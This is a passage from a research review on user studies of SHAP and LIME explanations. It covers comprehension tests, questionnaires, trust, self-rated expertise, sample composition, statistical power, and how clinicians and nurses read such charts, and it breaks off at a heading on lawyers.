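### Technically trained people

A lack of technical training doesn't explain the low scores either. The 46 participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* had experience in machine learning or data science, though about three quarters were new to explanation methods of this kind. Twenty-two used SHAP and 24 used LIME. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. The researchers called the five features F1 to F5 because pilot participants had relied on their associations with names such as "crime rate".

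In the first task, participants studied explanations of three low-price homes and answered questions about two new ones, such as how the value of F1 affected the chance of a low price. They got two points for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got nothing for "I do not know". The average score was 13.73 with SHAP and 11.42 with LIME, which is not a significant difference. The study calls this score comprehensibility, but participants had to both read the charts and apply the contributions from one home to another, which isn't always valid.

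The second task was to predict the model's answer for two more homes, both of which the model put in the wrong price class, so participants could not succeed just by working out the true class. SHAP users got 15 of 44 predictions right, or 34 percent, and LIME users got 20 of 48, or 42 percent. Guessing among three classes would give 33 percent. The overall scores for this task, which included other questions, were 5.64 for SHAP and 6.38 for LIME, again with no significant difference.

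Participants then saw explanations of further cases, including some that the model had got wrong, and answered the same questions about the same two homes. Their success rates rose to 52 percent with SHAP and 65 percent with LIME. The paper recommends showing people such cases. This may be good advice, but the gains could also come from answering the questions a second time, since no group repeated them without the new material.

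How difficult people found the questions was a poor guide to how well they did. After the first task, the researchers asked 20 participants which of the two homes had been harder, and 15 chose the first. One said that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. Yet none of these 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly. SHAP users as a group also scored lower on the second home, which was a harder case because the model was less certain about it. Participants had probably become used to the display and mistaken this for understanding.

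SHAP users who felt more confident had higher comprehensibility scores. Among LIME users, those with average confidence had a higher median score than those with high or low confidence. Each of these groups had only six to ten people, so this difference between SHAP and LIME may be due to chance.

Roughly three quarters of all participants said, correctly, that the first explanations didn't tell them enough to judge a new case. SHAP users also complained that the plots changed scale from one case to the next, so a long bar in one plot could stand for a smaller contribution than a short bar in another.

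### Asking people whether they have understood

Researchers use several kinds of questionnaire, often in the same study:

| Instrument | What it asks | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating with described levels | How deeply do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? | How the feeling of understanding changes during a session |
| Ease-of-understanding items | How easy was the output to understand? | Which display people find more comfortable |
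| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Is the explanation sufficiently detailed, complete and useful? | Whether people feel they got what they wanted |
| Confidence ratings | How sure are you of this answer? | Whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones |
| NASA Task Load Index | How demanding and frustrating was the task, and how hard did you work? | What it costs people to use the explanation |

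*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which was designed for people who have already worked with the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) prints a current version with eight statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only the first is about understanding how the model works. The others cover things like detail, completeness and usefulness.

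The seventh statement is that the explanations "show me how accurate it is". A Shapley chart contains no information about the model's accuracy, so someone who understands the chart should disagree. A participant who strongly agrees with all eight statements gets the highest satisfaction score despite misunderstanding at least one thing about the explanation. Researchers who use the scale with Shapley charts should therefore report the statements separately, as Baer and colleagues did in their study of curves, which also dropped the statement about accuracy.

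Researchers disagree about whether the scale is valid. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things such as how phones find directions. They concluded from these ratings and a check of the scale's content that it was valid. Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically. Eight people is a very small sample, and a scale that separates good explanations from bad ones does not necessarily measure whether people understood them.

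The results for the wavy curves suggest that people's feeling of having understood the AI is a poor guide to how well they can predict it. When the coloured band was always in the right place, 59 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When it covered only 55 percent of the right place, 37 percent still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Across all the groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with accuracy were at most 0.24. With fully correct explanations, those correlations were 0.28 to 0.43. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were misleading, and users usually can't tell when they are.

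Ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand predict comprehension somewhat better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* asked people how well they understood the model's decisions, how easy the output was to understand, and how likely they would be to use the chart to explain models to others. The combined rating had a correlation of 0.33 with tested comprehension, so it accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. In the house-price study, too, people who found a plot more informative answered slightly more questions correctly. Such ratings may help to compare displays, but they can't identify which customers have misunderstood their own charts. The same caution applies to clinicians' ratings.

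Confidence ratings for individual answers are more useful than an overall rating of understanding because researchers can compare each one with whether the answer was right. People who are just as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones can't know when to seek help.

Workload ratings are harder to interpret. A low score could mean that the display is clear or that people barely looked at it. In the loan study, the supervised group spent more than twice as long on the table as the crowd workers and made more accurate predictions, so some effort may be a good sign. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* used the NASA index but reported no results from it.

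Questionnaires and prediction tests cannot replace measuring people's decisions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier work which found that neither was a good predictor of how well people and AI systems perform together.

### Better comprehension, lower trust

Trust ratings are an even worse substitute for tests, as the experiments in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* show. The researchers deliberately used a biased model, which recommended loans for 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women in a test set. One of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, and only one of them got the loan. After each scenario, participants answered the comprehension questions, rated their trust in the model, and said whether they thought it was fair and whether it used discriminatory factors.

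These are the average scores for the six displays in the main comparison:

| Display | Tested comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles, which are curves like ICE curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
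| Anchors, which gives if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays with the lowest comprehension scores had the highest trust. They scored lower partly because they don't print the contributions that the test covered. The curves also contain information that wasn't tested.

Among individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28. The researchers estimated how much of this link was explained by perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. The remaining link between comprehension and trust was close to zero. This calculation assumes that noticing bias lowers trust, but people who already distrust a model may look harder for bias.

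Three follow-up experiments, with 380 new participants, changed the display or the model. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Adding curves to a chart that otherwise made bias easier to notice | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

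The first experiment shows that a clearer display of a biased model can lower trust. It doesn't quite prove that comprehension was the cause, since seeing a value printed for the applicant's sex may lower people's trust even if they understand nothing else. The comparison group also came from the earlier study, and groups recruited separately can differ. In the second experiment, trust rose when the model became fairer, as it should. The third result is more troubling because trust also rose when the model was exactly as biased as before and people understood it about equally well.

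Participants' opinion of the outcome affected their trust far more than the design did. They trusted the model more when they believed it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, almost three times the effect of replacing the biased model.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found a link in the opposite direction, with people who felt they understood more also trusting more. Adding AI-written text to explanation charts raised both perceived understanding and trust. The two studies differed in their materials and in what they measured. This one asked people whether they felt they understood, while the loan study tested their comprehension of a biased model. A bank that chose among the six loan displays by trust alone would pick the ceteris-paribus curves, whose readers were the least likely to notice that the model was biased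 against women.

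## Self-rated expertise and samples of mixed background

Participants in these studies range from crowd workers to data scientists, and most rated their own knowledge. Both facts make it harder to tell what the scores show about non-experts. A score depends on the participant's knowledge as well as on the explanation, and self-ratings are a poor measure of that knowledge.

### Three kinds of expertise

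At least three kinds of knowledge can affect how someone reads a Shapley plot. People who know machine learning know that a model can treat a feature in unexpected ways, and they may have seen SHAP before. People who know statistics are used to working with averages, negative numbers and unfamiliar axes, so they should find it easier to follow a plot from the baseline to the prediction. People who know the field where the model is used understand what the features mean and notice unusual cases, but they may answer from experience instead of from the chart.

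Someone can know a lot about one of these and little about another:

| Reader | Machine learning | Statistics and charts | Field of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing student looking at a loan model | High | High | Low |
| Epidemiologist looking at a hospital's model | Low | High | High |
| Experienced loan officer looking at a loan model | Low | Low | High |

An epidemiologist and a loan officer can both be non-experts in Shapley values, but a study that pooled their scores would hide a difference between them that matters when designing charts for loan officers.

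Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, show that knowledge of the field can strongly affect how people approach an explanation. They interviewed 39 people about a model that separates edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. Thirteen were mushroom experts, including professional mycologists and people who run large identification groups on social media. The other 26 were university students from computing, the social sciences and the humanities. Everyone looked at slides with SHAP waterfall and beeswarm plots, LIME charts, if-then rules and counterfactual explanations, and said aloud what they took from each one about recognising edible mushrooms.

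All 13 experts pointed out that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. Ten of them also speculated about how the model had assigned specimens to species, although its task was only to predict edibility. Some stopped interpreting the slides and talked about mushroom biology instead. Bobek and colleagues found that some experts fell back on what they knew because they couldn't read the chart, while others did so because they had decided it was useless for identifying a species. These two groups might have scored very differently on a comprehension test, but they behaved in much the same way in the interviews.

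The students mostly talked about the charts, and only a few asked whether the data matched real mushrooms. Bobek and colleagues report that students who were better at reading infographics didn't interpret the explanations noticeably better. But the study had only 26 students and no questions scored as right or wrong, so it could easily have missed such an advantage.

### Asking people, counting years and setting tests

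Studies measure expertise in several ways:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One self-rating, such as "How much do you know about AI?" | How knowledgeable someone feels | Different groups judge themselves by different standards |
| Job or degree | What someone trained for or does for a living | People with the same title vary widely in skill |
| Years of experience | How long someone has done the work | The work may never have involved explanations |
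| Graph-literacy test, in which people read ordinary charts | Skill with charts | It doesn't cover machine learning or the field |
| AI-literacy test | Knowledge of facts about AI | A participant can get the answers from a chatbot |

Most studies use a self-rating because it takes a few seconds. Xuan and colleagues also used a graph-literacy scale, but few others have.

In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) examined which other measures correlate with self-rated expertise. Their 38 participants rated their expertise in data science and their skill with numbers, the latter through questions such as "How good are you at calculating a 15% tip?" They also took two tests of numerical skill and a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Factor analysis, which groups measures that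 tend to rise and fall together, put the three tests in one group and both self-ratings in another. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.37.

Gleaves and colleagues conclude that self-rated expertise may reflect people's confidence more than their skill. This is plausible, but their data can't prove it, because they didn't test anyone's knowledge of data science, and someone can be good at data science without being unusually quick at probability puzzles. Two self-ratings may also correlate just because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

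In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a study of how data scientists use SHAP, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) originally included both a self-rating scale and an AI-literacy test with right answers in their recruitment survey. Almost everybody rated themselves highly, so they dropped the self-rating. About 400 people from Reddit and LinkedIn scored highly on the test, but the interviews showed that most of them knew far less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers threw out this round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted.

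In the second round, the researchers classed people who scored between 33 and 66 percent on the test as novices and those who scored at least 67 percent as experts. They also interviewed everyone about their work and occasionally moved someone to the other group. On average, the experts rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 out of 7 and the novices rated theirs at 4.5, a small gap given that the groups' test scores ranged from 39 to 94 percent.

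Years of experience also don't reliably predict how well any one person will read an explanation. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 data scientists about a model of people's incomes. One participant with two months' experience of machine learning was rightly suspicious of a spike in the model's results for people in their late thirties. Another, with four years' experience, saw nothing suspicious even though the researchers had deliberately scrambled the explanation. On average, though, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately.

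### Why self-ratings do not share a scale

People tend to judge how much they know by comparing themselves with the people around them. Suppose a computing student and a history student would each score 10 out of 20 on a machine learning test. The computing student feels behind because their classmates average 14, and rates their own expertise 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The history student's classmates average 4, so the history student chooses 5. A researcher who counts everyone above 4 as an expert will classify only the history student as one, even though both students have the same knowledge.

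The wording of self-rating questions adds to the problem. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may count that as knowledge of AI, while a statistician who has never used one may not count years of fitting models. People who know little about a subject may also not realize how much there is to know.

The same difficulty affects ratings of the explanations themselves. In the mushroom study, the experts rated the explanations as "rather understandable", while the students without a technical background rated them as "rather incomprehensible". However, the interviewers recorded feeling overwhelmed as the experts' most common reaction, and it was much more common among them than among the students. The experts may have meant that they understood what the slides were about, or that they understood enough to reject them.

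Bobek and colleagues didn't fully rely on self-ratings either. Some students claimed to know a lot about mushrooms, but the researchers assumed that none had certified skills and kept them all in the non-specialist group. That was probably sensible, but it means that they divided the groups by their own judgement and not by the questionnaire.

A poor measure of expertise can also hide real effects. Suppose that people's self-ratings have a correlation of 0.37 with their actual skill, the figure that separated the two groups of measures in Gleaves and colleagues' study. Suppose too that skill has a correlation of 0.50 with scores on a SHAP test, and that self-ratings are related to the scores only through skill. The correlation between self-ratings and scores is then

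$$0.37\times 0.50\approx 0.19$$

A small study that finds no link between self-rated expertise and test scores is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference. To have 80 percent power, meaning it would detect a real effect four times out of five, a study needs about 30 people for a correlation of 0.50 and more than 200 for a correlation of 0.19. Small sample size can't fully explain the result of the house-price study, which had 546 participants and found that people who claimed more knowledge of AI did slightly worse.

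Self-ratings are more useful when they concern a particular task. Kaur and colleagues asked data scientists how confident they were that they understood the charts they were shown, and these ratings correlated at 0.49 with accuracy in reading the charts. Part of this correlation may come from the study's design, because half the participants used a simpler kind of model with its own charts instead of SHAP, and they were both more accurate and more confident.

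### The same explanation with two different averages

When a sample contains both novices and experts, its average score depends on the mix. Suppose novices get 45 percent of the questions about a chart right and experts get 85 percent. If a share $p$ of the sample are novices, the average score in percent is

$$45p+85(1-p)=85-40p$$

With the same explanation and questions, a sample with 70 percent novices scores 57 percent on average, and one with 40 percent novices scores 69 percent. This 12-point gap is twice the overall difference between the force plot and the bar chart in the house-price study.

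The mix can even make a better chart look worse. The second row of this table shows a redesigned chart that helps everyone by five points:

| | Novices | Experts | Average with 70% novices | Average with 40% novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 45% | 85% | 57% | 69% |
| Redesigned chart | 50% | 90% | 62% | 74% |

If one team tests the original chart on a sample with 40 percent novices and another tests the redesign on a sample with 70 percent, the original scores 69 and the redesign 62. Random assignment within one large experiment largely prevents this problem, because both charts get roughly the same mix of participants. Comparing separately recruited groups carries this risk, as with the redrawn plots in the house-price study.

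The overall average score also gives little information about the novices in the sample. If 40 percent of participants are novices and the overall average is 69 percent, the novices could have averaged anything from 22.5 percent, if every expert answered perfectly, to 100 percent, if the experts averaged 48. With 70 percent novices and an overall average of 57, the novices' average could still be anywhere from 39 to 81 percent. A bank that wants its customers to get at least 60 percent right would need the novices' average reported separately.

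### Groups of five and ten

Reporting novices and experts separately solves this problem only if there are enough people in each group. With $n$ people per group, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80 percent power, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, is roughly

$$d\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The formula gives 1.25 for ten people per group and 1.8 for five. Exact calculations, which allow for the extra uncertainty in very small samples, give about 1.3 and 2. If scores have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, as they did in Naqvi and colleagues' study, a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 22 points with ten people per group, and about 34 points with five.

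*Explaining AI Without Code* tested DashAI, free software that lets people build models without programming, with ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. The main text doesn't define either group. Participants used the software to produce and interpret several explanations, including one made with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any kind of model. Half of each group looked at the explanations one at a time and half looked at them together, so each combination of expertise and viewing format had only five people.

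Sixteen of the 20 participants succeeded at the KernelSHAP task. The paper gives only this combined figure, so anywhere from six to all ten of the novices may have succeeded. Even if all four failures were in one group, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant, because a split that uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time if the groups were equally able. Success also required people to operate the software, so it doesn't measure only whether they understood the contributions.

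The novices rated the explanations more favourably than the experts did, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.082). The researchers compared the groups by classifying each person's average rating as above or below the median, which discards information and is a particular problem with only 20 participants. The difference may well be real, but it wouldn't show that the novices understood more. The experts were especially critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were, and people who know what an explanation could contain are more likely to notice what is missing.

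Naqvi and colleagues gave participants ten multiple-choice questions. The 11 novices got 80.9 percent right and the 12 experts got 74.2 percent. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to their studying the SHAP plots thoroughly while the experts skimmed them. The interviews support this description of how the groups worked, but the scores don't establish a real difference in performance. Given their spread, the scores are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for experts to a 21-point advantage for novices. Researchers would need about 100 people per group to detect a true gap of the size observed. Participants could also use other methods to answer the questions, so the scores don't measure only how well they read SHAP.

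These novices were also data scientists, and nearly all the participants had postgraduate degrees. In a study of bank customers, they would have counted as experts. Studies use the word "novice" differently, so a reader who collects results about novices may be combining results from people with little in common.

### Where the participants come from

Most ways of recruiting participants favour people who are likely to do well, so a low score from such a sample is more informative than a high one. If graduates can't add up the contributions in a plot, people with less education probably can't either. But graduates' success wouldn't show that other people can do it too.

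For the house-price study, Collaris and colleagues recruited crowd workers with degrees and paid them £3 for 25 minutes. These graduates' trouble with signs and additivity probably extends to the wider public, but their high scores on ranking questions may not. However, crowd workers have less reason to concentrate than someone reading about their own loan, so they may sometimes do worse than real borrowers would.

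Students and staff recruited through university mailing lists are used to learning from unfamiliar charts and taking tests, and they may know the researchers. Bobek and colleagues warn that teachers interviewed students in their study, which may have influenced what the students said. A student may be reluctant to tell a lecturer that a chart is baffling, or may feel obliged to find something clever to criticise.

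*Colleagues and their contacts.* Kaur and colleagues recruited 11 data scientists for detailed interviews through a mailing list at a large technology company. This suited a study of data scientists, but it would be a poor way to find non-experts, because even an accountant at such a company hears a good deal about models. Asking participants to recommend others makes a sample even more uniform, since people tend to know others with similar backgrounds. If a chart does well among colleagues, that shows at most that it's worth testing on other people.

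Using a different channel for each group is the most awkward case, because the groups then differ in more than expertise. Bobek and colleagues met their students at the university and spoke to the mushroom experts by video call. Several of the experts teach the public about mushrooms or present popular online channels, so they were used to talking about mushrooms at length. This may partly explain why they dropped the charts and talked about biology. Equally knowledgeable but less talkative mushroom pickers might have stayed with the slides.

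Participants also drop out. Gleaves and colleagues recruited 86 people, but only 43 finished at least one test, and only 38 of those completed the questionnaire. Those who stayed were probably more patient with unfamiliar software than those who left, and patience is likely to help people understand a SHAP plot too.

### Data scientists as the standard

The evidence on data scientists doesn't justify treating trained people's answers as the right ones and measuring non-experts by how close they come.

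Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists using an income dataset in which they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of high earners with 38, the average age. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values and made the model predict unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Only four of the data scientists noticed that something was wrong. One of the others said that age 38 seemed to have the most positive influence and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems that the researchers had prepared, and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

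The survey then asked 197 data scientists to describe the axes of the charts in their own words. About half of them had seen SHAP charts, and the rest had seen similar charts from a generalized additive model, a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. All of them had access to a tutorial. These are the results for the axis that shows the contributions in a local explanation, with both kinds of chart combined:

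| Description of the axis | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
| Wrong | 54.6% |

People who got it wrong often thought the numbers were the model's predictions or the correct answers for each case. Describing an axis is harder than choosing among four answers, and someone who only repeats the title "SHAP value" may know more than they wrote. But those who mistook contributions for predictions had misunderstood the basic idea. If researchers marked a borrower's description against the most common answer from this group, they would mark down a borrower who got it right.

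Half of the survey's participants saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, as they should have. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and few mentioned suspicion of the data, the model or the tool.

Kaur and colleagues advertised on social media as well as within the company, and accepted anyone who rated their machine learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. The "data scientists" therefore include people with modest self-rated experience, so the 5.6 percent may understate what experienced SHAP users can do.

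More specialised training doesn't necessarily prevent the mistakes. *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, describes a study in which Dennis Collaris, Hilde Weerts and others compared data scientists' expectations of feature importance with what the techniques do. Gradient techniques measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in a feature. Ablation techniques, which include SHAP, measure what happens when the feature's value is unknown or replaced with other possible values. Many interviewees expected something their technique didn't provide, and some thought feature importance combined both ideas. Weerts says that even some researchers who work on explanation methods think the two are the same.

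This mistake leads someone to think that the 45-year-old with a contribution of +20 would score higher at 46. The article shows that specialists make it but gives no figures on how often. Collaris suggests that data scientists should check each explanation before anybody else sees it. That would help with faulty data and coding errors, but a data scientist who confuses the two techniques could pass the confusion on to the insurance clerk who receives the chart.

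The answer key for a comprehension test should therefore come from the definition of the contributions and what the display shows. Trained participants are still useful as a comparison. If most of them fail a question, the researchers should check its wording before concluding that non-experts lack understanding. If they do well and the non-experts don't, training or general education may explain the difference.

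### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to ask about experience instead of knowledge. A computing student and a history student will understand "Have you ever trained a machine-learning model?" in much the same way, but they will interpret "How much do you know about AI?" differently. Questions about experience are crude, since they don't distinguish someone who followed one tutorial from someone who has done the job for ten years, but they take no longer to answer than a self-rating.

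Short tests of chart reading and numerical skill give better information than self-ratings, but they lengthen the session, and people who do badly on them may start the SHAP questions discouraged. Putting the skill tests last can reduce this problem, although participants will then be more tired. Online tests also need some protection against chatbots. The follow-up interviews that exposed the problem in Naqvi and colleagues' study are effective but expensive. Sessions in their final study averaged more than an hour, and each participant received $40.

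In the doctoral thesis *Amélioration des explications attributives locales pour appuyer l'analyse prédictive par apprentissage automatique*, Escriva (2024) plans a study of doctors that measures expertise in two ways. Each doctor would rate their expertise in cardiology from 1 to 10 and state their position, such as cardiologist, another kind of doctor or sixth-year student. They would answer both questions in each of three rounds, at least a week apart. If a doctor's self-rating fell from 8 to 5 between rounds while their position stayed the same, the researchers would know not to put much weight on small differences in the ratings.

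The plan also guards against bias from the mix of participants. Each doctor would judge the same nine patients in every round and, by the end, would have seen each patient with the medical data alone, with the model's prediction added, and with both the prediction and the explanation. Because each doctor's answers are compared with their own answers under other conditions, a sample with more cardiologists can't by itself make explanations look helpful, though it can change the size of the average benefit if cardiologists and students respond differently. However, doctors may remember patients or drop out between rounds. Escriva hoped to recruit at least 100 participants and considered national mailing lists, but noted that researchers who use them lose control over who takes part.

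Studies that compare novices with experts need to report both groups' scores and sizes. Readers can then work out the average for whatever mix they care about, as with the 45 and 85 percent above. A bank whose customers are 95 percent novices would expect them to average 47 percent on that chart. This works only for characteristics that the researchers measured, and only if each group is large enough to give a reliable average. If only five novices took part and their scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, the margin of error on their average would be about 21 points either way.

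Recruiting enough novices and experts to compare them is the most expensive remedy. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups with 80 percent power takes about 64 people in each. Testing whether a new chart helps novices more than it helps experts takes far more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If the chart's benefit to novices exceeds its benefit to experts by half a standard deviation, a study needs about 126 novices and 126 experts to use the old chart, and as many again to use the new one. That is just over 500 people, half of them experts, who are harder to find and cost more.

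A team that only wants to know whether borrowers understand a chart can avoid most of this expense by leaving out experts and recruiting only people who will receive the explanation, including those who left school early. The study would not show whether nurses or data scientists understand the chart, but its average would describe the people the bank has to write to.

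## Doctors, nurses, lawyers and fraud analysts as readers

A cardiologist looking at a SHAP chart for a heart patient already knows what most of the features mean and which ought to matter. That knowledge could help with reading the chart, since a long red bar beside a dangerously high blood value will make immediate sense. But a doctor might also rely on it instead of reading the chart, glancing at the top bar, finding the expected feature, and concluding that the chart and the prediction must both be sound. These two cases are hard to tell apart because most studies of professionals have asked for their opinions instead of testing them with questions that have right answers.

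### Heart specialists and an early-warning chart

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. The interviewees saw a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that a heart-failure patient will soon get suddenly worse. Everyone saw the same patient and prediction with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes that would lower the risk, and an if-then rule. The interviewers briefly introduced each explanation before asking about it.

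In a study by Haas and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. But seven showed some confusion about it. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The researchers report that a short explanation cleared up such problems, but they didn't test whether it had.

Ten participants said that the chart agreed with their own view of the case. One cardiologist expected the most important value to be NT-proBNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain, and the chart matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". This doctor may have read the ranking correctly, but could have given the same answer without reading the chart. Two senior cardiologists had checked beforehand that the case and its explanations were medically plausible, and nobody in the interviews had to read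 a chart that contradicted what they knew.

Some comments went beyond what the chart shows. Nine people spoke positively about it as a guide to the prediction's accuracy, which contributions don't show. One cardiologist would "factor this into medication dosing" and look into problems such as anaemia. Low haemoglobin is a good reason to look for anaemia even without the chart, but the haemoglobin bar doesn't show that treatment would lower the risk. Another cardiologist saw this danger in the table of changes, which suggested that more haemoglobin would mean less risk. The cardiologist warned that somebody might give a transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step". Medical knowledge was enough to avoid the bad conclusion, without knowledge of how the software worked.

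One nurse wanted the chart to include normal ranges. Clinicians usually compare a patient's values with those of healthy people, while SHAP compares the patient with an average. In the data behind this model, 95 of 173 observations came from patients who had already got worse. If the baseline came from the same data, it would be a risk of about 55 percent. A mildly abnormal value could then lower the prediction because other patients' values were worse, and a clinician who took the zero line to mean "normal" would misread the bar for that value.

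### Agreement as a test of the explanation

Other hospital staff have liked SHAP less. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies from 2020 to 2024. Five of them reported staff's views of SHAP, and in four of those five, people had trouble understanding it. Clinicians in one study called the plots "confusing and not really self-explaining" and complained of too many dots. A participant in another said, "I am not a mathematician." The German specialists had an easier task because they saw a plain bar chart of seven familiar values and had somebody to introduce it.

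Negative percentages and percentages that didn't add up to 100 also confused staff. Shapley contributions often look like this, so clinicians used to pie charts need to be told what the total should be.

Van Dort and colleagues found that staff mainly used explanations to check predictions, and more readily accepted those that fitted their clinical knowledge. A clinician in one of the studies said an unfamiliar biomarker would raise a question: was the system producing "utter nonsense or did we [clinicians] just not know about this?"

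This is a sensible way to use an explanation. If a model puts a patient at high risk mainly because of the room they are in, a doctor should be suspicious, but has to read the explanation chart to notice the problem. A plausible explanation can still accompany a bad prediction. For the toy model's patient with a fever and no cough, a doctor would approve of the direction of both contributions, yet the model puts this patient's risk at zero. An explanation can also look wrong because the reader has misunderstood it, for example by taking a negative bar to mean that a higher value would be healthier.

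### Clinicians who accepted wrong predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten hospital doctors in Pavia, Italy, about predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. After watching a training video, each doctor reviewed ten real cases with explanations from SHAP, from a small decision tree made by the AraucanaXAI method, and from a Bayesian network, a model that represents how features depend on one another. The doctors rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

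SHAP got the best ratings on both questions. It was the favourite in 72 percent of the infectious-disease specialists' reviews but only 44 percent of the emergency doctors'. An emergency doctor who thought aloud during the task liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use, so people may prefer a familiar form of explanation as well as familiar content. One doctor from each specialty reviewed each case, and their ratings showed less than moderate agreement for every method.

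The researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, but the doctors agreed with 86 percent of the predictions, or 8.6 out of ten on average. Even if every doctor accepted all five correct predictions, they must have accepted an average of 3.6 of the five wrong ones, or 72 percent.

Bergomi and colleagues see a risk that explanations make people rely too much on AI. Their study can't show that the explanations caused overreliance, because no group saw the predictions without them. The wrong predictions also always came last, after five correct ones that may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Many of these cases seem to have been borderline, so a doctor could reasonably have agreed with the model.

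Still, experience did not appear to protect the doctors, since those with more years in their specialty tended to agree with the model more often. The three who said they had some familiarity with AI agreed least, accepting 70 to 80 percent of its predictions. With only ten doctors, these patterns may be due to chance. The two who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree, and both accepted nine of the ten predictions.

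### Nurses and their shifts

Nurses at a teaching hospital in Taiwan see SHAP explanations about their own working hours. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed 156 nurses for six months after the hospital introduced a new scheduling system. All of them had an hour of training, partly on how to interpret SHAP. Eighty-two (53 percent) looked at the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. In a survey, 122 said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, and 100 said they had found ways to improve their scheduling priority.

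At least 40 of those 122 nurses can't have looked at the explanations regularly. They may have looked occasionally, had a manager explain the chart to them, or answered positively to be polite. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often nurses looked at the explanations, not whether nurses understood them.

Even a nurse who understood the SHAP contributions perfectly might not know why they had to work on Saturday night. SHAP explained a model that predicted each nurse's capacity for work from 18 features, such as fatigue and recent overtime. A separate program then drew up the schedule, considering minimum staffing, rest periods, fairness and everyone's preferences. Colleagues' requests may therefore partly explain a Saturday night shift, but the explanations showed nurses only their own data, to protect privacy. A comprehension test for these nurses should ask whether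 working less overtime last month would have got them the night off, and should include "cannot tell" as an answer. The 100 nurses who had found ways to improve their priority may have thought they could work this out from the chart.

Managers said that showing the explanations reduced complaints, but the schedules had also become fairer, which is a simpler reason for nurses to complain less. New nurses' share of the night shifts fell from 42 percent to 27 percent, the same as their share of the staff. Nurses who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look.

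### Lawyers and a refused loan

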